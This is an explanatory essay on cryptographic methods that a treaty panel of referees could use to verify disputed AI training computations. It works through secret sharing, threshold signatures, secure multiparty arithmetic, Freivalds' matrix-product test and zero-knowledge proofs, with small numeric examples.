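Suppose any two of three referees should be able to recover the secret 5. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each referee one value of the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. Referee 1 gets f(1) = 8. Referee 2 gets f(2) = 11, which leaves 0, and referee 3 gets f(3) = 14, which leaves 3. The secret is f(0), and each pair of referees can calculate it by multiplying their shares by fixed weights and adding:

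| Referees | Calculation | Remainder modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 × 8 − 1 × 0 = 16 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 × 0 − 2 × 3 = −6 | 5 |

A single referee learns nothing about the secret. Referee 1 knows that the line passes through 8 at x = 1, but each of the eleven possible secrets gives one such line, and all of them are equally likely. For a threshold of q, the dealer uses a random polynomial of degree q − 1 instead of a line, and the weight for referee i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other participating referees j.

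A referee can lie about its share. If referee 2 announces 1 instead of 0, referees 1 and 2 calculate 2 × 8 − 1 = 15 and recover 4 instead of the secret, 5. In 1987, Paul Feldman found a way to expose this. The dealer publishes a disguised version of each number in the formula, for example by using it as a power of 2 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. The secret 5 becomes 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9, and the slope 3 becomes 2^3 = 8. Anyone can then calculate what referee 2's disguised share should be: 9 × 8^2 = 576, which leaves 1. The true share passes because 2^0 = 1, while the false share fails because 2^1 = 2. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret from its disguised version.

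### A signing key that nobody has held

The dealer knows the secret, so rival states would have to trust the dealer. To avoid this, every referee can act as a dealer. Each draws its own random line and sends the others their values, and each referee adds up what it receives:

| Dealer | Line | Value for referee 1 | Value for referee 2 | Value for referee 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee 1 | 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
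| Referee 2 | 9 + 7x | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Referee 3 | 3 + 5x | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Sum | 5 + 3x | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The referees end up with the same shares as before, but nobody has ever known the key, 5. The referees can still calculate the public key, 9, by multiplying the disguised constants.

The last referee to contribute can look at the others' disguised numbers and choose its own line to bias the public key. *Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that prevents this. According to the paper, the bias is harmless for Schnorr signatures, a common family of threshold signatures, but makes another family, ECDSA, insecure. The protocol was designed for Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, and for committees of 16 to 64 members that create a key at most once every fifteen minutes. A treaty panel would be smaller and would need a new key far less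 often. The protocol requires the members to agree on the order of all messages. If they do this among themselves, it works only if fewer than a third of them are corrupt, the same limit that applies when a panel must agree on which filings arrived in time.

Breidenbach and colleagues also assume that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. An intelligence service would more likely read the published list of referees and then decide whom to approach. *Adaptive Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Cryptosystems* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who choose their targets during the protocol. It reports that recent attacks make forgery practical against some schemes with committees of roughly 200 signers. A panel of five is much smaller, but its designers should still look for a security proof that covers this kind of attacker.

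### Signing together

To sign a ruling, the referees use their shares without ever putting the key together. Suppose referees 1 and 3 sign, in a simplified version of a Schnorr signature:

1. Each draws a fresh random number, say 4 and 9. These add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11. They publish the disguised numbers, whose product is 2^2 = 4.
2. A hash of that 4, the public key and the text of the ruling gives a number, say 2.
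3. Each adds its random number to the hash times its weight times its share. Referee 1 gets 4 + 2 × 7 × 8 = 116, which leaves 6. Referee 3 gets 9 + 2 × 5 × 3 = 39, which also leaves 6.
4. The two results add up to 12, which leaves 1. The signature is the pair (4, 1).

Anyone can check the signature with the public key, 9. It is valid because the two sides of the check, 2^1 = 2 and 4 × 9^2 = 324, are equal modulo 23.

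*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies the protocol in full. FROST gives every signer a second random number, tied to the message and the list of signers, which blocks forgeries that worked against earlier schemes. A signer must never reuse its random numbers, because the other signers could then recover its share of the key. A chip with a faulty random number generator would therefore endanger other rulings as well as the one being signed.

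Any referee in a FROST signing session can halt it by refusing to take part or by sending a bad share. The other referees can tell who sent a bad share, but the protocol cannot identify a referee that stays silent, and a silent referee can blame its network. With a threshold of three out of five, the panel can try again with a different set of three referees, and a wrapper protocol called ROAST automates the retries. It takes three of the five referees to block every attempt, as in an ordinary vote.

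BLS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, need less coordination. Each referee signs on its own, and anyone can combine enough partial signatures into one. The referees don't need a preliminary round to set up random numbers, so a slow referee can't hold up the others. In *BLS Signatures*, Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking a signature takes 2.7 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 0.08 for ECDSA. Either is fast enough for a panel that issues a few rulings a year. Their specification is still a draft and has no section on threshold signing.

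### Is a joint signature better than a list?

The panel could also publish a list of separate signatures. Five signatures of 64 bytes each take 320 bytes, so a joint signature would save a negligible amount of space. If a ruling is valid only with three of the five signatures, it is as hard to forge as one with a three-out-of-five joint signature.

The list has the advantage of showing who voted how. A FROST signature looks like a single signer's and doesn't reveal which three referees took part. Boneh and Komlo call a scheme accountable if the signature identifies every signer and no group of signers can frame another group. Accountable signatures suit the one-step check, where votes should be traceable. A FROST signature suits questions of judgement better, because it hides the votes from outsiders. But the signers still know who took part, and if the decision must be unanimous, so does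 everyone else.

Cryptographers have also built signatures that hide the signers from the public but reveal them to whoever holds a tracing key. The referees could split that key as well, so that tracing a vote requires, say, four of them. But captured referees who cast the false vote could refuse to help trace it, unless the tracing key went to a separate group.

Joint signatures are more useful when a machine has to act on a ruling. If AI chips check that a panel has approved new rules, a joint signature lets each chip store a single public key, which stays the same when the panel's membership changes. If the chips stored a list of the referees' keys instead, somebody would have to update every chip whenever a referee left.

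Neither form shows that anyone did the computation. A valid signature on "the entry is 44" proves that enough seats approved that sentence, even if all of them signed without multiplying anything. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate each message before signing it, but the signature scheme can't enforce this. A laboratory that connects its signing key to a script approving every request still produces valid signatures.

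### Replacing a referee

Referees can pass a key on to a new panel without reconstructing it. Each old referee splits its share among the new members as if it were a new secret. Suppose, working modulo 11, that old referees 1 and 2 hold 8 and 0 and choose the lines 8 + 4x and 6x. The three new members receive 1, 5 and 9 from referee 1, and 6, 1 and 7 from referee 2. Each new member doubles the number from referee 1 and subtracts the number from referee 2, because the referees' weights are 2 and −1. The new shares, 7, 9 and 0, lie on the line 5 + 2x, so the key is still 5.

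Breidenbach and colleagues allow the new panel to have a different size and threshold. A panel can also use the method to refresh its own shares regularly. If a thief steals one share before a refresh and another after it, the two shares lie on different lines and don't reveal the key.

This works only if the old referees delete their old shares. Nobody can verify that a government has deleted a 32-byte number, and two former members who kept theirs can still sign rulings in the panel's name. Creating a new key and revoking the old one is safer after an unfriendly departure. Any q referees can also secretly pass the key to a group they choose, and outsiders would see the same public key as before. A handover needs q of the old referees, so whoever can block a ruling can also block a handover, a problem similar to the blocked appointments that closed the WTO's appeals court.

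### What the standards cover

A panel adopting threshold signatures today would find good specifications for parts of the process. Connolly and colleagues published one of these, FROST, through an internet research group, and state that it is not a standard. FROST does not specify how to generate keys, except in a version that relies on a trusted dealer, which rivals would reject. It needs only a suitable mathematical group and a hash function, so states that distrust each other's preferred curves could agree on a different one. FROST is not designed to resist quantum computers, which matters if a ruling has to stay unforgeable for decades.

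The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is collecting designs for threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for specifications, open-source code and measurements, and NIST plans a public analysis of the submissions. By mid-October 2026, teams had presented 60 previews in three rounds, according to NIST. They include FROST, threshold BLS, several ways to generate keys without a dealer, and at least three threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Deadlines for the full submissions were still to come. NIST aims to build a body of reference material, and any standard would come later.

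Brandão and Peralta require submissions to prove that keys stay secret when some members actively cheat. They allow designs in which a cheater can stop the computation, if availability isn't critical. That is often sensible for a company protecting its signing key, because the company can try again later if a signature fails. Availability is critical for a treaty panel, because one of the parties may benefit from delay. Designers must discuss how to replace corrupted members but don't have to provide a method, and they need only argue, not prove, that their design is secure against attackers who choose their targets as they go. Treaty negotiators would have to set stricter requirements.

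### Hiding the data from the referees

Secret sharing can also reduce the risk that referees leak the disputed tensors. If five referees all receive the tensors and each independently has a 5% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 23%. If the prover instead splits the data so that only three or more referees together can read it, the chance that three or more leak is 0.1%. Two allied referees won't leak independently, so the true figure is higher. This protects the data only from the referees, since a challenger who has repeated the run already has it.

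The referees can do arithmetic on data that none of them can read. To add two secrets, each referee adds its own shares of them. Suppose the referees hold shares 8, 0 and 3 of the secret 5, and shares 3, 4 and 5 of the secret 2, taken from the line 2 + x. Their sums are 11, 4 and 8, or 0, 4 and 8 modulo 11. Referees 1 and 2 recover 2 × 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The referees send no messages until they recover the result. Multiplying a secret by a number that everyone knows works the same way.

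Multiplying two secrets is harder than adding them. If each referee multiplies its two shares, the results are 24, 0 and 15, which are 2, 0 and 4 modulo 11. These don't lie on a line, because (5 + 3x) × (2 + x) contains an x² term. Two referees therefore can't recover the product, but all three can by using the weights 3, −3 and 1, since 3 × 2 − 3 × 0 + 4 = 10, which is 5 × 2. To continue calculating, they have to put the shares back on a line by resharing, as they do when they replace a member. Resharing requires the referees to exchange messages, so multiplication does too, while addition doesn't.

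In general, multiplying shares this way with a threshold of q takes 2q − 1 referees, so a panel of five can do it with a threshold of three but not four. Higher thresholds require another method, in which the referees prepare shares of random products in advance and use them up one by one. The preparation usually takes much more work than the calculation itself.

### Freivalds' test

Recomputing a whole matrix product on shares would require a lot of communication. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a product without recomputing it. To test whether AB = C, the checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. Computing Br first avoids multiplying two matrices, which takes far more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector.

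In the small example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover's C has rows (19, 22) and (44, 50), but the 44 should be 43. With r = (2, 1), Br is (16, 22) and A(Br) is (60, 136). But Cr is (60, 138), so C is wrong.

The test can miss an error. With r = (0, 1), the false entry is multiplied by zero and C passes. If the entries of r are random modulo a prime p, a false C passes with probability at most 1/p. This is because some row of C differs from the same row of AB. Once every entry of r is fixed except one that multiplies a difference in that row, only one of the p possible values of the remaining entry makes the differences cancel. For a prime near 2^61, the chance is less than one in a billion billion.

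The prover must commit to C before anyone draws r. A prover that knows in advance that r will be (2, 1) can change the second row of C to (44, 48), and the two errors cancel because 44 × 2 + 48 is still 136.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in models with about eight billion parameters, computing AB takes 69 billion multiplications. The test takes three matrix-vector products, or 50 million multiplications. The test helps even more when the matrices are secret. If the referees choose r publicly, they can compute their shares of Br and Cr without exchanging messages, and need messages only to multiply A by Br. With a second public random vector s, they can compare s(A(Br)) with s(Cr) instead. Each referee then computes its shares of sA and Br alone, and the panel only has to multiply two secret vectors of 4,096 numbers. This raises the upper bound on the chance of missing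 an error to 2/p.

The amounts below follow from the matrix sizes, assuming a panel of five referees with a threshold of three and 8 bytes per number. They exclude the safeguards against referees who lie about their shares.

| Check on shares | Multiplications per referee | Data each referee sends to each other referee |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute AB | 69 billion | 134 megabytes |
| Freivalds' test with one random vector | 50 million | 33 kilobytes |
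| Freivalds' test with two random vectors | 50 million | Tens of bytes |

The prover also has to send each referee its shares of A, B and C, about 400 megabytes, which takes about three seconds on a 1-gigabit link. An ordinary computer can do 50 million multiplications in about a second. If the test fails, the referees should learn only that it failed, because the size of the difference would reveal something about the data. They can hide the size by multiplying the difference by a secret random number before opening it.

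The hard part is making sure the shares match the prover's commitments. A dishonest prover could commit to one matrix during training and give the referees shares of another. To rule this out, the referees would have to compute the matrices' hashes from the shares. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks, and each block takes over 20,000 logical operations that require the referees to communicate. At 2 bytes per number, the three matrices fill about 1.6 million blocks, so hashing them takes more than 30 billion such operations, while the test itself needs only 4,096 secret multiplications. The prover could use a hash better suited to arithmetic on shares, but it would have to use that hash throughout the training run, and such hashes are usually slower on ordinary machines.

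If the prover has committed to each row and column separately, the referees can check just one entry on which the parties differ. The row and column fill 256 blocks, which reduces the hashing to about 5 million operations, plus a few more for the hash tree. This check is enough to show that one party is wrong about that entry. Freivalds' test is for when nobody has named an entry, such as in a random audit of a product that no challenger has repeated.

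### What rounding does to the test

Freivalds' test relies on A(Br) being exactly equal to (AB)r, and rounding breaks this equality. If the chip's number format can hold only even numbers at this size, the chip rounds the correct 43 to 44, and an honest prover fails the test.

Allowing a tolerance weakens the test in two ways. First, the entries of r have to be small, for instance 1 or −1, because "close" has no useful meaning modulo a prime, where a tiny fraction can become a huge whole number. One test then misses an error up to half the time, so the panel needs about forty tests to reduce the chance of missing it to one in a trillion. Second, each entry of Cr combines the rounding errors of 4,096 entries of C. If these errors are independent, their sum is typically √4,096, or 64, times as large as a single one. The test can therefore miss a false entry that is off by less than about 64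 ordinary rounding errors, although checking that entry directly would expose it.

The test stays exact if the sums contain no rounding. With 8-bit integers, which Donaghy and colleagues used for most of their arithmetic, each product is at most 16,384 in size. A sum of 4,096 of them stays below 68 million, so the results are exact whole numbers. The prover would have to commit to these sums before rescaling them, and the referees would check the rescaling separately. The 4-bit format of Rhyner and colleagues also allows exact sums in most cases.

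For ordinary floating-point formats, the referees can imitate the chip's rounding on shares, one addition at a time. Each addition means comparing two secret numbers, shifting one of them and rounding the result. If that takes 20 exchanges of messages, and a message takes a tenth of a second to travel between continents, the 4,096 additions for one entry take over two hours. A treaty panel could wait that long for a single entry, but imitating a whole matrix product this way would be impractical.

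### Who can stop the computation

Some protocols keep the data secret even if all but one of the referees are captured. In those protocols, any referee can stop the check, just as any member can block a panel that must decide unanimously. Cryptographers have proved that no protocol with this level of secrecy can avoid this.

In 1986, Richard Cleve studied two parties who want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. Each needs a result to fall back on if the other quits. At the start, the two fallback results are independent of each other, and at the end they are the same. So at some point one party must know more about the result than the other, and it can quit if it dislikes the likely result. Cleve proved that in any protocol with r rounds, one party can bias the coin by at least an amount proportional to 1/r. The same weakness appeared in drawing a panel by lot, where the party that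 reveals its number second can refuse to reveal it.

The result also applies to panels in which half or more of the members may be captured, because a captured half can act as one of the two parties. A general method that always delivered an output could also toss a fair coin, so no such method exists for these panels. The proof assumes that there is no trusted outsider or device, and that a party can see the latest messages before deciding whether to continue. The result holds even if the parties use unbreakable encryption.

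Later work showed that Cleve's result rules out a general guarantee but still allows some useful computations. Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or showed in 1989 that referees can compute any function with a guaranteed output if more than half of them are honest and they can broadcast messages to everyone and receive them on time. Dov Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell proved in 2008 that even two parties can compute some functions fairly, including which of two numbers from a small range is larger.

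For a prover that hands out shares of its data and then leaves, a simpler argument is enough. Suppose the panel must be able to finish without any t of its n members. The other n − t must then hold enough information to finish alone, so if all of them are captured, they can use it to read the data. To keep the data secret from s captured referees, s must be smaller than n − t. For a panel of five, this gives the same numbers as the voting rules:

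| Shares needed to use the data | Captured referees who can read the data | Referees who can stop the check by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Captured referees risk less by privately pooling their shares than by voting falsely, because a false vote leaves a signed record and pooling leaves no trace. On a panel with two seats for each bloc and one neutral seat, a bloc that wins over the neutral referee has the three shares needed to read the prover's data. Negotiators may therefore want a higher threshold for reading data than for ruling, but it would then take fewer referees to stop the check.

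Cryptography can at least help show who caused a stoppage. In protocols with identifiable abort, the honest referees agree on which member cheated. Brandão and Peralta are particularly interested in this property because a panel can then remove the cheater and try again. The parties' agreement could also make a seat's owner pay for each stoppage its referee causes. But if a referee allied with the prover makes the computation fail just before a guilty verdict, the prover still gains some time.

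### Proving one step to everyone

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the vote in the one-step check. The prover publishes a short file showing that it knows matrices A and B that match the committed hashes, and that multiplying them in the declared way gives the committed output. Anyone can check the file, and it reveals nothing else about A or B. A false claim would pass only if the prover broke the underlying cryptography or found a bug.

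No referee sees the data, and a captured referee cannot block the result. The prover can refuse to produce a proof, but an honest prover can produce one without anyone's help. The rules can therefore treat a missing proof as a failed claim without giving the challenger's allies a veto. That veto was the main objection to this default when the referees had to vote.

The obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. Arun and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which proving a single forward pass of a 125-million-parameter model took more than a minute. Newer systems may be faster, but Yao and colleagues judged in April 2026 that proving the computation of a realistic floating-point model is orders of magnitude slower than running the model. They add that current tools cannot follow a GPU's order of operations or accept results within a tolerance.

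A narrowed dispute involves much less computation than a whole model. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, or 1.4 milliseconds on a GPU that does 100 trillion per second. If proving takes 10,000 times as much computation, the estimate that Arun and colleagues use for whole programs, a proof would take around 14 seconds on that GPU, or nearly four hours on an ordinary processor a thousand times slower. These times are rough, because proof software rarely uses a GPU as efficiently as matrix software does, and hashing the matrices inside the proof adds computation. Freivalds' test reduces the computation needed for the multiplication, as it does on shares.

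For a single disputed entry, the proof has to cover only 4,096 multiplications and additions in the declared order and the hashes of one row and one column. Hashing that row and column takes about 6,000 times fewer blocks than hashing the three full matrices. Current proof systems should handle a computation of this size. I think proving one entry is the most promising way to settle the arithmetic when the inputs are secret, though someone would first have to write the exact rounding rules as a proof statement and test them.

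Each state could check the file with software that it wrote itself, so neither would have to trust the other's chips or experts. Some things would still need trust:

- The statement has to describe the right operation. If it omits one rounding step or checks the wrong hash, every correct verifier will accept false claims.
- Proof systems are complicated, and audits of rollups keep finding bugs in them. Five of the 60 previews that NIST lists include zero-knowledge proofs, so common reference designs may be some years away.
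- Certain proof systems start from a secret number that would let anyone who kept it forge proofs. Several states can create it jointly, and one honest participant who deletes its part is enough. Other systems avoid the secret but have longer proofs.
- The prover's own software could leak data through a flawed proof, so the prover has to trust it too.

A mistake in the statement is the most serious of these, because both sides would probably work from the same text. Both sides could test the statement before any dispute by each trying to prove false products of matrices that aren't secret. The panel would still have to rule on anything outside the calculation, such as late filings.
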